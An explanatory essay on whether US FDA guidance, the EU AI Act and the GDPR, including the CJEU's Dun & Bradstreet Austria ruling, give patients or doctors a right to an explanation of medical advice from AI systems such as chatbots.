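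Another example comes closer to requiring disclosure of what caused a recommendation. A program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device, partly because the doctor gets no information about the key variables that influenced its recommendations. The maker of a conventional prediction program might use feature attribution to provide this information. For a chatbot, an attribution chart could look like the required information but still be a poor guide to what influenced the answer.

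A tool that answers doctors' questions from medical papers may have a better chance of exemption, because the FDA's list of potentially exempt functions includes matching a patient's information to published research. But a list of references may not be enough. In one FDA example, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the review condition because doctors cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

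### Why urgent advice fails the condition

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions exempt, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. This is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared. Its treatment of software for heart conditions shows how much the timing matters:

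| Software for health professionals | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules if the software meets the other conditions |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack | Device |

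Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical. Advice to "seek emergency care now" surely involves such a decision. If the woman's doctor had received that advice from a program made for doctors, even an excellent explanation would not have made the program exempt. The FDA's reasoning is sensible, because an explanation cannot prevent over-reliance if nobody has time to read it.

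### Why the exemption does not cover patients

The woman's chatbot does not qualify for the exemption because she is not a health professional. The FDA states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. The chatbot would not qualify even if it gave reasons and sources that she could easily check.

That does not mean the FDA requires such software to explain its advice to her. On its web page for the guidance, the agency confirms that its existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Under some of those policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for functions it considers low-risk. Covington describes the 2026 guidance as silent on consumer-facing tools and AI. The guidance does mention software for patients, but only to explain that the exemption does not cover it and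 to refer readers to other policies.

It is also uncertain whether a general-purpose chatbot is legally a device. The definition depends on a product's intended use, and a company can state that its chatbot is not meant for diagnosis or treatment even though many people use it that way. That position would be harder to defend if the company marketed the chatbot as a way to check symptoms. Either way, the condition about reviewing the basis gives the woman no right to an explanation of the advice she received.

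### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Medical software can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, setting prices for health insurance, prioritising emergency calls and triaging emergency patients.

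Article 13 applies to both groups. It requires the maker to design the system so that "deployers" can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output. Most of this information describes the system in general, and "where applicable" allows for systems that cannot explain individual answers.

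Deployers are organisations or people who use a system professionally, such as a hospital or a doctor. The woman using a chatbot at home is not a deployer, so Article 13 does not directly entitle her to anything.

Article 86 gives people a right to ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision that affects them on a system's output, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

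Suppose a hospital uses a triage program and then leaves the woman in the waiting room for six hours. She could ask why, and the hospital might reply that the program rated her as low urgency, that a nurse accepted the rating, and that they gave most weight to the absence of chest pain. This reply describes the procedure and gives the hospital's reasons. Article 86 does not clearly require the hospital to explain how the program arrived at its rating. But if the nurse accepted every rating without question, it would be hard to state the main elements of the decision without that explanation.

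Article 86 also has a surprising gap in that it excludes programs that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If such a program misreads the woman's heart scan, the article gives her no right to an explanation, even if the error harms her more than the wait does.

Neither article is likely to help patients soon. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on makers, so lawyers could argue about when it takes effect. But it depends on the same high-risk category, which makes it hard to use before December 2027.

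Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a triage system under the Act depends on the purpose its maker gives it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. People asking it about symptoms does not alone make it one. If a hospital sets up a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergency patients, the hospital changes that purpose and takes on the duties of a maker. For the chatbot on the woman's phone, the Act's main requirement is only that the company make sure she knows she is talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

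### The GDPR and an explanation of what actually happened

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply when the decisions involve health data. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

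The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet, rated her credit as too poor. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient. An expert appointed by another court thought she should get the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the year around her own assessment, so that she could check this information.

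The CJEU ruled that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy the law. It also reports that the firm must explain the procedure behind the actual profiling result if it gave the customer a different one.

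Of the rules described here, this comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation of the cause. The words "actually applied" rule out both a plausible story that an organisation makes up afterwards and a justification that played no part in the refusal. But the court does not expect organisations to hand over the details of their software. An accurate statement of what would have changed the result may help the customer more.

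The ruling would be hard to follow with a chatbot. Suppose a health insurer lets a chatbot decide, with no human involved, whether the woman can see a heart specialist, and the chatbot refuses. The insurer could list the data it supplied, but it might not know how the chatbot used them. It could test changes to her record, including several at once in case more than one part of it was enough on its own to cause the refusal. But these tests would give average refusal rates, which might not explain the refusal she received.

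Under the ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person can see. The CJEU also held that national law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as the Austrian law did. So an insurer could not withhold the chatbot's hidden instructions merely by calling them secret. But a judge cannot order an insurer to disclose a cause that nobody has identified, although the judge could find that the insurer has failed to meet its duty. The credit firm used a formula, so the court did not have to decide how much an organisation must find out about a model whose workings it cannot describe.

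The ruling probably does not cover the advice to seek emergency care, because the woman decided whether to follow it. Since she could ignore the advice, it would be hard to argue that it amounted to an automated decision, even though people rely heavily on such advice. Her position would be different if an ambulance service used the same chatbot to decide, without human involvement, whether to send a crew.

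She can still use the ordinary right of access in Article 15, which covers any organisation that processes her personal data, whether or not it makes automated decisions. If the GDPR applies to her chatbot's company, she can ask for a copy of her messages and of any notes or medical records it has stored about her. The copy could show that the chatbot had access to a note about her father's heart attack, or to someone else's diagnosis, but it would not show what caused the advice.
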